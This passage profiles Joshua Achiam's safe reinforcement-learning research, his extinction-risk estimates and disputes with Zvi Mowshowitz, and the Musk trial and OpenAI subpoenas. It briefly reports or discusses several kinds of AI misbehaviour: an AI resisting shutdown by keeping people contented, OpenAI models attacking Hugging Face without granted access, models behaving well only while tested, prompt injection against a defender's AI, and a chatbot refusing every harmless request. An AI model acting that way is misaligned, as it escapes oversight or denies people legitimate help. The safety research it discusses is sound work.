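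The comparison was a little unfair to CPO because Ray and colleagues left out the safety margin used in 2017, which had made up for almost all of the algorithm's errors in the earlier tests. They also ran each test only three times, with hand-tuned settings. Still, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The Lagrangian methods did not solve the problem either. With Doggo, they kept safety violations low but earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward, and a robot that makes so little progress has few chances to hit anything.

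Ray and colleagues also defended constrained reinforcement learning against researchers who doubted that it helped with alignment. The doubters argued that a designer who can write a faulty reward function can write a faulty cost function too, so constraints would only move the problem. Ray and colleagues replied that a system could learn its costs from human judgments, just as it can learn its rewards, and that prohibitions should carry over from one job to another better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. This is reasonable, but they offered it as a conjecture and did not test it, and all their experiments used predefined costs.

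Other researchers kept using the work. *GUARD* (2023), a later set of tests, was built partly on Safety Gym and partly on *Spinning Up*, the teaching resource Achiam wrote in 2018 to help newcomers learn practical skills in deep reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) still discussed average cost over training as a measure, and noted that many benchmark studies looked only at the final policy. OpenAI's interest had faded by then, and by 2026 a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, was a better starting point for newcomers. According to Safety-Gymnasium's notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Safety Gym's code was last changed on 19 November 2021.

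### PID Lagrangian methods

After Safety Gym exposed the weaknesses of CPO, as Achiam wrote in his doctoral dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he turned to the Lagrangian methods that had outperformed it. These methods were simple and usually ended up within the cost limit, but in most of the tests their costs first overshot the limit or swung above and below it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the swings with an idea from control engineering.

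The ordinary Lagrangian penalty overshoots, much like someone in a cold shower who keeps opening the hot tap further until the water is warm enough. The hot water takes a while to arrive, so by then the tap is much too far open. Similarly, the penalty grows for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, when the robot no longer needs such a large penalty. The robot then becomes overcautious, the penalty shrinks, and the cost climbs again.

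Engineers call this integral control, because the controller responds to the sum of past errors. A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller also responds to the present error and to how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues used one to set the penalty.

Suppose the limit is 25, the robot's measured cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the accumulated penalty so far is 0.5. In one experiment with a limit of 25, Stooke and colleagues used an integral weight of 0.001 and a proportional weight of 0.1. The cost is 15 over the limit, so the ordinary update gives:

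*0.5 + 0.001 × 15 = 0.515*

The PID update starts from the same 0.515 and adds 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 for the present error. If the derivative weight is also 0.1, which is an assumption made for this example, the rise of 10 in the cost adds another 0.1 × 10 = 1:

*0.515 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.015*

The penalty, λ, determines how much of each change to the policy goes towards cutting cost rather than earning reward. The share for cutting cost is λ/(1 + λ), which rises from 33% to 34% under the ordinary update and to 75% under the PID update. The ordinary update would reach 75% only if the cost stayed at 40 for 168 updates.

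Now suppose the robot improves, and its cost falls to 25 and then to 20.

| Measured cost | Ordinary penalty | PID penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.515 | 3.015 |
| 25 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 20 | 0.510 | 0.010 |

The extra penalty disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. Below the limit the proportional term turns negative and cancels most of what is left, so the robot can go back to learning its task. The derivative term never goes below zero, which means that it resists a rising cost without slowing a fall. (In their experiments Stooke and colleagues also scaled the costs down to a tenth and smoothed the noisy measurements, which this example leaves out.)

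On Safety Gym, the new penalty damped the swings in cost, and the robots earned high rewards at lower total cost than with the ordinary method. Stooke and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, keeping the ordinary update and raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.1. This eliminated the swings in cost, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots learned less of their task.

Two years later the advantage looked smaller. *Saute RL* (2022), which presented a new method, found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. In one task with a wheeled robot, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary method and 16.8 with CPO. But in the worst 1% of cases the cost was at least 83 with PID and 64 with the ordinary method. The new method brought the average down to 0.2 for slightly less reward.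 The researchers had an interest in that result, but it suggests that Achiam's algorithms had become standard points of comparison and that other methods were outperforming them.

### Rule Based Rewards

The usual way to train a chatbot is to have people rate its answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and reward the chatbot according to the predictions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), on which Achiam was fourth author, described how this can go wrong. When judging answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. The first model the team trained on raters' scores refused every harmless request in the test, because the ratings contained too few examples of needless refusals with low marks.

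Their method replaces most of the ratings with written rules. They broke the desired behavior down into yes-or-no statements, such as that the answer contains a short apology, criticizes the user, or supplies at least part of what the user asked for. The rules rank combinations of these statements. If a user asks for malware, the ideal answer apologizes briefly and declines, a refusal with a lecture ranks lower, and an answer with working malware ranks last. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming question that sounds violent, the chatbot should help, and a refusal ranks low.

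During training, a separate language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The training program adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary score for helpfulness.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. A small program then adjusted the weights so that the total scores put the answers in the right order as often as possible, aiming for a gap of at least 1 between a better answer and a worse one. For example, if the helpfulness score is 3 for working malware and 1 for a polite refusal, the rules have to give the refusal at least 3 more points than the malware, 2 to make the totals equal and 1 for the gap. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so when the policy changes, researchers can rewrite the rules instead of paying for new ratings.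 People labeled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

The grader has to be a capable model. The largest model graded 93.6% of the statements correctly, but the smallest got only 43.8% right, which is worse than chance.

The team compared three versions of a large chatbot using human evaluators who did not know which version had produced each answer. F1 combines the two percentages into a single score that is low if either one is low.

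| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The version trained with rules scored higher on F1, but the version with human safety ratings was safer. The rules version was 2.7 percentage points less safe and had 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. If the two kinds of mistake have equal opportunity to occur, a company that thinks a harmful answer is more than about four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the human ratings. The safety gap was wider on 790 real prompts that a filter had flagged as unsafe, where about 4% of answers contained forbidden content with the rules and 0.2% with the human ratings.

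Such a company could also increase the weights on the rules. When Mu and colleagues did this by hand in a smaller model, it was nearly as safe as the version trained on human ratings and made far fewer needless refusals. But F1 treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad, so somebody still has to decide how much worse one is than the other.

The method is slightly surprising given Achiam's earlier work. In 2019 he and his co-authors called it inadequate to combine safety and performance in a single reward with a fixed trade-off. Rule Based Rewards does roughly that, since it adds a safety score to a helpfulness score and has no separate limit on harm. The fitted weights partly address the earlier complaint that a designer could not check a penalty before training, because the researchers could check beforehand whether the combined score ranked sample answers correctly. They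 also kept a separate, explicit list of what the chatbot must not do, as Achiam had been recommending for robots.

### Who decides what is acceptable

None of these methods determines what the limit should be. CPO would try to keep a robot under a limit of 2,500 collisions just as it would a limit of 25, and Ray and colleagues wrote that a human selects the threshold. In the chatbot paper, Mu and colleagues assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already decided which requests were unsafe and how the model should respond, and they explicitly put the design of those policies outside the scope of their work.

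Achiam had begun to worry about this kind of gap by the time he finished his doctorate. In the epilogue of his dissertation, he complained that most AI safety researchers seemed not to know how other engineers handle danger. People who build aircraft or nuclear plants list the hazards, set requirements, review them at fixed stages, and treat safety as a property of the whole system, because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. He called Safety Gym's hazards crude and said it was no use for judging whether a real product was safe. He wrote that even the best constrained algorithm could not make a chatbot give reliable medical advice if nobody had first assembled correct medical data and tests to check the answers against. He wanted researchers to build such data and tests for each field. He credited GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as co-author of the final paragraph.

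In 2021, Achiam's answer to the problem of safety was better engineering practice. By February 2026, his answer had become more political. In a forum talk that OpenAI recorded, he said that society has to negotiate which risks are acceptable because no algorithm can settle that question. He said the system that has to be safe includes the people around the technology, and that it must produce "good and acceptable outcomes for everyone who's a part of it".

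Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. It might be content with 25 minor collisions a month, while pedestrians, who could be hurt and get none of the profit, might accept two. Better training could reduce collisions without reducing deliveries, but some trade-off would remain, and measurements of the robots would not show whose preference should count. Learning the costs from human judgments, as Ray and colleagues suggested, would help find out what people want. Someone would still have to choose which people to ask, and the raters who favored an American hotline show how much that choice can matter.

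However, an agreed limit is of little use if engineers cannot enforce it, and they often could not. CPO broke its limit in nearly all of the Safety Gym tests, and the rule-trained chatbot still gave some forbidden answers. Achiam's argument supports doing the social work as well as the technical work, but it is a weaker reason for a particular researcher to move from one to the other. "Everyone" is also a demanding standard. In aviation, one of the fields he had cited as a model, regulators set the acceptable level of risk without requiring every passenger to agree.

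## Achiam's views on AGI and extinction risk

Achiam's research dealt with harms that engineers could count, such as collisions and forbidden answers. He also had views on whether AGI might kill everyone, which nobody can measure in an experiment. He published most of these views on his website and on Twitter between 2021 and 2024.

### Two models of risk

In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, an undated essay on his website Just Josh, Achiam described two pictures of the future that he thought lay behind many arguments about AI safety. He had written it by 12 November 2022, when he linked to it in a Twitter thread.

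Achiam compared one view of the future to chaos theory, the study of systems in which a tiny change at the start makes an enormous difference later. In this chaos model, people today live in a short window in which small decisions about AI settle the long-term future of the universe. Those decisions either save everything worth having or lose it permanently.

He compared the other picture to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how a gas behaves by averaging over its molecules. One molecule makes no difference to the pressure in a tire. In this picture, many AI systems arrive gradually, and sudden jumps average out. The worst catastrophes are unlikely, and things will most likely go well if enough scientists work on safety, ethics and alignment. On this view, people should mostly attend to near-term problems, because their efforts now will hardly affect the far future.

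Achiam described his position as "something like 10% View 1 and 90% View 2", where View 1 is the chaos model. He thought large numbers of systems acting together would dominate the long term, and doubted that anyone alive could do much about an AI that commanded the energy of a galaxy. But he warned that people could easily bring AI into the world in ways that did great harm or shut off future benefits. He wanted the field to find out which model was more accurate and divide its effort accordingly.

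The 10% weight Achiam gave the chaos model could justify a lot of effort to prevent permanent catastrophe. Suppose an hour of that work does 100 times as much good if the chaos model is right as an hour spent on ordinary harms does if the statistical model is right, and each hour is wasted if the other model is right. With Achiam's weights of 10% and 90%, the expected good from the hour on catastrophe is about 11 times as large.

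The comparison with a gas also has a weakness. Averaging works on molecules because there are so many of them and they move almost independently, but if most of the world's AI systems were copies of a few models, they might all fail in the same way at the same time. Achiam raised this danger himself in the November 2022 thread, worrying about "correlated risk" from AI systems running many things in ways that people could not explain.

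### The estimate of extinction by 2032

In that thread Achiam expected AGI within two decades and thought it would take roughly one more decade to build. He considered extinction risk real but thought people greatly exaggerated the chance that an AGI would kill humanity as a means to some other end. The AI researcher David Krueger (2022) replied the next day that Achiam had made many good points that the field underrated, but added that he had "several significant disagreements".

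Achiam expected bottlenecks to prevent a new system from becoming superhuman in many fields within its first week. He also thought that murder would be a poor strategy for an AI trying to avoid being shut down, because it could make people so happy that they wanted to help it. He compared this to the way physical processes tend to settle into low-energy states. The analogy is weak because it gives no reason to think that keeping eight billion people happy would be easier for an AI than disabling them. An AI that keeps people contented so that they never switch it off has also taken control of them. Achiam partly allowed for this when he wrote that some futures might look like an existential catastrophe to one person and a glorious utopia to another.

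He took accidents more seriously, because an obedient, well-meaning AGI could help people do something dangerous if they asked it to. He expected critics to answer that such a system would warn its users, but it could not if it saw only part of the plan, since three laboratories might each ask it for one harmless-looking component of a weapon. He also wanted safety researchers to listen more to people who study AI's social effects, because many of the dangers involve an AI persuading someone to feel or believe something.

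In a comment on *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*, a September 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter about AI, a reader quoted the Achiam estimate that made the thread notorious as "P(Misaligned AGI doom by 2032): <1e-6%", which is less than one in 100 million. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes a clarification in which Achiam gave a different event a probability of 1e-6, without the percent sign, which is one in a million.

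| What would happen | Period | Achiam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doom from a misaligned AGI | By 2032 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone dead, with no cause specified | 10 years | 1 in a million |
| Everyone dead, with no cause specified | 100 years | "Much less than 100%" |

The two small figures can both be right, because a misaligned AGI is only one of the things that could kill everyone. Achiam may also have misused the percent sign. He gave no precise figure for the longer period, and "much less than 100%" is consistent with an estimate of 1% or 40%. He added that an AGI could contribute to extinction without intending it, for instance by helping scientists solve a problem that then lets them build a superweapon.

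Achiam wrote that anyone who put the chance that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" at 5 to 10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly". In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. That is at least 100,000 times Achiam's ten-year figure, though Hubinger was writing about a later decade and had much stronger AI systems to consider.

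### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz wrote his analysis in October 2024 to correct a mistake. He had thought Achiam was OpenAI's head of alignment and had accused him of lecturing people that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. After reading more of Achiam's posts, he apologized and accepted that Achiam believed the risk was real, worked to reduce it, and criticized people who dismissed it. Achiam checked a draft for major errors but does not seem to have published a reply to the arguments.

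Mowshowitz first objected that Achiam's estimate of one in a million was too confident. Even on the narrow question of whether everyone would be physically dead by 2032, he did not see how Achiam could be so sure that his understanding of AI was right. If there is one chance in 1,000 that this understanding is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction within the decade if it is, that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000, ten times Achiam's whole estimate. To defend his number, Achiam would have needed evidence that ruled out nearly every way he could be mistaken.

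They also disagreed about what to assume when nobody can describe a specific disaster. In June 2023 Achiam wrote that people should discuss how likely particular scenarios were instead of arguing about extinction risk in general. Mowshowitz replied that this method implicitly assumes that any future nobody has imagined will be good. He believed that good outcomes would happen only if people engineered them. Their disagreement is close to the difference between Achiam's two models, and listing more scenarios would not settle it.

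A more technical dispute concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because these help with nearly everything. In March 2023 Achiam pointed out that anyone can rewrite a goal to include the method. For example, "cut hospital waiting times" can become "cut waiting times by opening one extra clinic on Saturdays", and an AI with the second goal has no use for power. He argued that nobody knew how many possible goals were harmless in this way, and that researchers should investigate instead of assuming an answer. Mowshowitz accepted the logic but thought that the goals people would actually give an AI were mostly the dangerous kind, and that existing models already showed signs of the behavior. Achiam was right to ask for evidence, but Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because someone who can specify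 the method has already done much of the work they wanted an AI for.

In April 2023 Achiam argued that an AI would not have to seize power, because there was market demand for handing complex decisions to AI with little human oversight. A safety strategy that relied on keeping AI away from power was therefore "dead on arrival", he wrote. Mowshowitz largely accepted this argument. But Achiam concluded that a struggle between people and AI over resources was unlikely, because both sides were ready to collaborate, and Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite. If everyone sends out an AI agent to make money for them, the agents compete with one another even if each collaborates happily with its own user, and anyone who keeps making their own decisions falls behind. AI systems also sometimes act without waiting for people to give them access, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.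 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated that incident.

Achiam proposed the same remedy as in his dissertation, detailed work in each field, and now applied it to questions such as how an AI should avoid ruinous financial losses or how much computing power it could allocate to its own retraining. As early as March 2021 he had written that "we'll get there" if the field adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. Mowshowitz thought those practices necessary but far from sufficient, partly because customers want general-purpose agents for vaguely defined tasks. Rules for handling money and separate rules for political neutrality might not help much when a candidate asks an agent to run a whole election campaign. An AI might also behave well only while it is being tested, a problem aircraft engineers don't have with wings.

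They also disagreed about whether alignment researchers should study human values first. Achiam complained in July 2023 that many researchers did not seem to know what they were trying to protect, and asked how they could make an AI share values they had hardly tried to understand. Mowshowitz answered that researchers must first learn how to give an AI any chosen values, and that if people stay alive and in control, they can decide on the values later with the AI's help. His plan depends on whoever controls the AI leaving the choice open to others, yet he wrote that he was less concerned about exactly which humans got to choose. Achiam's later work on OpenAI's mission dealt with the question of who gets to choose.

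The dispute was partly about tone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone, wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centers that broke an international ban. For this, Achiam had accused him of calling for violence. Mowshowitz called the accusation unfair, arguing that every treaty ultimately relies on force. He feared that such hostility would shut out the people with the strongest concerns. By March 2024, however, Achiam was also writing that the discussion had swung too far towards "everything is fine" and that unconcerned optimism was indefensible.

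### AGI in hindsight

In November 2022 Achiam expected AGI to take about another decade, but by February 2026 he thought it had almost arrived. He told OpenAI's forum that current systems were "pretty close by most subjective measures" to what people would once have considered AGI. He said that within a couple of years people would look back and conclude that they had crossed the threshold, though they might struggle to say when.

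This prediction fits the gradual change of the statistical model, but it makes AGI a poor trigger for safety measures. A company that planned to add safeguards once it had built AGI might add them a year late. It would instead need a trigger it could measure in advance, such as a score on a particular test.

The change in timing also affects the extinction estimate. For example, if Achiam thought in 2022 that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving early enough to kill everyone by 2032, and later became nearly certain that it would arrive that early, his extinction estimate should have risen about tenfold, unless he had also become more confident that AGI would be safe. In the talk, he called the risks "quite substantial" but gave no new estimate.

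He mentioned three gaps that people in the field still pointed to: AI did worse than humans at a long tail of tasks, could not yet reliably complete very long ones, and lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from a few examples as it works. He expected research to close all three, but told the audience to treat OpenAI's researchers as the real authorities. As evidence on continual learning, he cited the ability of GPT-3 and later models to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. This evidence is only partial, because the model itself does not change, and what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

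### Achiam's figures for task length and METR's

For task length, Achiam relied on a well-known graph from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines the graph's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The human times come from people with relevant expertise. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take an expert five hours, not to how long the AI works. The AI might finish such a task in twenty minutes, or fail.

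Achiam put the length of task that AI can "reliably" do at around five to ten hours for the best models, doubling about every seven months. The lower end is close to the 4 hours and 50 minutes that AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, gave for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But the measure is based on success half the time, which is not reliable. An agent with a 50% chance on each of four separate tasks would finish all four about 6% of the time.

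The growth rate he gave was probably already out of date. On 25 February, the day before OpenAI posted the talk, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still gave the seven-month figure but said that METR's latest results had turned excitement into panic. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 revision of its tests, called seven months the old estimate and put the new pace at about tenfold a year. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

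| | Achiam, February 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 5 to 10 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Doubling time | About 7 months | About 3.6 months |
| Growth in a year | About 3.3 times | About 10 times |

In the nearly nine months between the two, a horizon of 5 to 10 hours would have grown to about 12 to 24 hours at Achiam's rate and about 27 to 54 hours at METR's later rate. The reported 27 hours is just above the first range and at the bottom of the second, so Achiam's figures gave a fair idea of the level models would reach, even though his rate was too slow. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR also warned that the abilities were becoming harder to measure, a problem Achiam had mentioned when he said people were debating whether the graph was still useful.

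The post on METR's revision described a tenfold yearly pace and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. The gap in task length was therefore closing faster than Achiam had told his audience. The long tail of tasks is a separate matter. METR mostly tests software work with checkable answers, so a model that can do three days of an engineer's programming may still be bad at running a restaurant.

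### Cyberattacks and the limits of intelligence

The venture capital firm a16z posted Achiam and Jaffee's interview, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (2026), on 4 August, 11 days after Achiam's last day at OpenAI. The firm still introduced him as chief futurist, so he had probably recorded the interview before he left. According to the firm's summary, he believed society might already have entered an era of AGI without fully recognizing it. In February he had put that recognition up to a couple of years away.

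Much of the interview was about cybersecurity, including what happens when AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. According to a paraphrase by Antoine Buteau, Achiam worried that governments might use AI to secretly stockpile zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A government that did not know what its rival had stockpiled could misjudge a crisis. He also warned that an attacker could turn a defender's AI against its owner by planting malicious text in data the AI reads. Defenders could not assume they had blocked every such attack, because attackers can keep trying new inputs.

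Achiam saw two possible restraints on attacks. The worst attacks in the near term might need so much computing power that cloud companies would notice them. Smaller criminals might also use a flaw first and expose it, so that it could be fixed before a government used it for something worse. Neither would do much to restrain governments. A state with its own data centers does not have to rent computers from a cloud company, and the second restraint works only if criminals find the same flaws as the state.

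Buteau also reported Achiam's more speculative idea that AI models might eventually approach a physical limit, because a given amount of energy and space can support only so much computation. The best-funded developers would then end up with models of similar ability. Achiam said he could not tell how far away the limit was and wanted a mathematical model before forecasting. If he was right, no AI would stay far ahead of the others indefinitely, which would support his preference for the statistical model. That would be less comforting to people if all the AIs were far more capable than humans.

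### Social safety nets

In the February talk Achiam was more worried about how fast the economy would have to adjust. He said the agricultural revolution took millennia, the industrial revolution centuries, and computers decades. AI, he said, had gone from near-gibberish in 2015 to solving open research problems in 2025. Normally, when a cheaper way of making something appears, firms adopt it or go out of business, and workers eventually move to new jobs. Achiam doubted that this process could keep up, and wanted governments and others to consider expanding social safety nets or creating new kinds.

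He also thought markets could misjudge who would lose from AI. He said IBM's share price had recently fallen about 10% on talk that an AI product could write COBOL, an old programming language that IBM specializes in and many financial systems still use. Achiam suggested IBM might gain instead, because customers already trusted it and its experts could do more with the new tools. He therefore wanted everyone to have access to AI and know how to use it.

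Access to AI would not help everyone who ended up worse off. If IBM needed half as many COBOL programmers because each had become twice as productive, the company could prosper while the programmers it laid off looked for work, even if they all knew how to use the same AI. They would need an income while they retrained, which is the case for a safety net. Achiam did not say how large it should be, who should pay for it, or whether OpenAI should contribute.

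## Two disagreements, with Musk in 2018 and with OpenAI in 2025

Achiam argued with other researchers online for years, but he twice challenged people who had power over OpenAI. In February 2018, a few months into his first job there, he told Elon Musk in front of nearly the whole staff that racing to build AGI was unsafe. OpenAI later used this episode in its defense in court. In October 2025, as head of the Mission Alignment team, Achiam publicly criticized OpenAI for sending legal demands to small nonprofits.

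### The meeting in February 2018

In 2018, OpenAI was small enough for a junior researcher to argue with a founder face to face. Achiam testified in May 2026 that about 50 people worked there when he joined and that it felt like an extension of a graduate student lab, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He was now leaving the board, and at a farewell meeting Altman asked him a few questions and then let the employees ask theirs.

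Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported Achiam's account of what followed. Musk said that Tesla would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers as OpenAI, which gave him a conflict of interest. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to move faster on his own. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to build AGI. Achiam joined in and called such a race an "unsafe proposition".

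Both men argued from safety. As Achiam understood him, Musk wanted to build AGI quickly because someone else might get it first and misuse it. Achiam was worried because nobody yet knew how AGI would come about. He told the court that researchers could not rule out starting a system one night and finding the next morning that it could break encryption and take over the world, KTVU reported. By 2022 he expected bottlenecks to prevent such a sudden leap. Every laboratory can make Musk's argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they all have less time for safety work. But Achiam's objection also applies to OpenAI, which by the time of the trial was competing with Anthropic and with Musk's own AI company, xAI. All three were preparing to sell shares to the public.

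Achiam testified that Musk became defensive, then "snapped and called me a jackass". At the next staff meeting, his colleagues Dario Amodei and David Luan gave him a small gold statue of the back half of a donkey. Wired's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* quoted the inscription: "Joshua Achiam, never stop being a jackass for safety."

### Achiam's testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion. At the trial he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

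OpenAI called Achiam as a witness on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony, apparently to undermine Musk's account of himself. If Musk had left OpenAI to race towards AGI, and had insulted an employee who asked about safety, jurors had less reason to believe that he sued out of concern for safety. The story had little bearing on the legal claims, which were about donations and promises. About two weeks earlier, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported.

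Musk had already denied calling anyone a jackass, though he said he might have used a phrase like "don't be a jackass". OpenAI's lawyers brought the statue to court and handed it to the judge, but Musk's side objected and the jury never saw it. (A Chinese report on Achiam's departure two months later, 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), said the court had displayed it.) The statue is good evidence that Musk used the word, because Achiam's colleagues gave it to him years before Musk sued. But "don't be a jackass" could have prompted the same joke, so the statue doesn't settle which version is right. It also isn't evidence of what Musk planned to do at Tesla.

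Musk's lawyers responded by questioning Achiam's motives. They asked about his tense exchanges with Brockman, and he agreed that good managers can push hard enough to make people angry, which made Musk's outburst look more ordinary. They also asked about his shares in OpenAI, which gave him a large financial interest in its success. Local News Matters reported that he valued them at more than $10 million, while KTVU gave the figure as more than $50 million. Lopatto (2026) wrote that he had sold more than $10 million of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth, so the lower figure may be for the shares he had sold.

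One of the lawyers then quoted a post in which Achiam said he believed Musk was doing his best for humanity. Achiam asked when he had written it. She said January 2025, and he answered that Musk had since done things that undermined his confidence. Lopatto thought he was "running circles around this lawyer". His answer was a little awkward for OpenAI, though, because OpenAI wanted the jury to conclude, roughly, that what Musk said at the farewell meeting proved bad faith. By January 2025 Achiam had known about Musk's remarks for almost seven years, and he evidently had not drawn that conclusion.

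On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whose memory of 2018 was correct.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

Achiam's 2025 dispute with OpenAI grew out of the same lawsuit. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August 2025 the company served two subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode is an AI policy nonprofit that then had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

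Encode had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case, supporting some of Musk's claims. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill to go public, on 10 October. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports his allegation that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the state was still debating the bill. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Calvin conceded that a subpoena to Encode's office about Musk might have been in good faith. His main complaint was that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

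The text of the subpoena supports that complaint. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published its nine requests, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Six were about Musk, other named outsiders such as Meta, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and every document Encode held about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". If a former OpenAI employee had texted Calvin about the bill's whistleblower protections, Calvin would have had to give OpenAI that text, even if neither of them had ever mentioned Musk.

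OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Instead, he said, it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury the group in paperwork just before the attorneys general of California and Delaware ruled on the restructuring. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* found that, whatever OpenAI intended, the requests were broad enough to swamp some of the groups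 with paperwork and legal fees.

### Achiam's criticism and Kwon's defense

Achiam replied to Calvin on X the same day, writing that, at "possibly a risk to my whole career", he would say "this doesn't seem great". He said the views were his own and declined to give an opinion on SB 53, but he commended Calvin for speaking up. He also said he had lately been describing his role as something like a "public advocate", a bolder role than the one OpenAI's spokesperson described after the team closed.

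His argument was mostly about trust. He recalled what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, when Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that the company had used the threat of taking back departing employees' equity to stop them criticizing it. Achiam called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" and said OpenAI had recognized its mistake and corrected it. He concluded that the company could lose all the trust it had if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He argued that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He was objecting because, in his view, companies come to misuse power through a series of borderline choices that nobody objects to.

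Kwon defended the subpoenas. He said it was odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on it. In a second post he said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce.

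Kwon had a point about Musk. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, and Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, accepted that the company could therefore seek evidence from outsiders. But he said the requests had to be narrow and these were not. He pointed out that Encode's brief already gave information about its funding, and that the Midas Project and two other subpoenaed groups had not filed a brief. They had all campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but by that standard OpenAI could have suspected almost anyone who disliked the plan.

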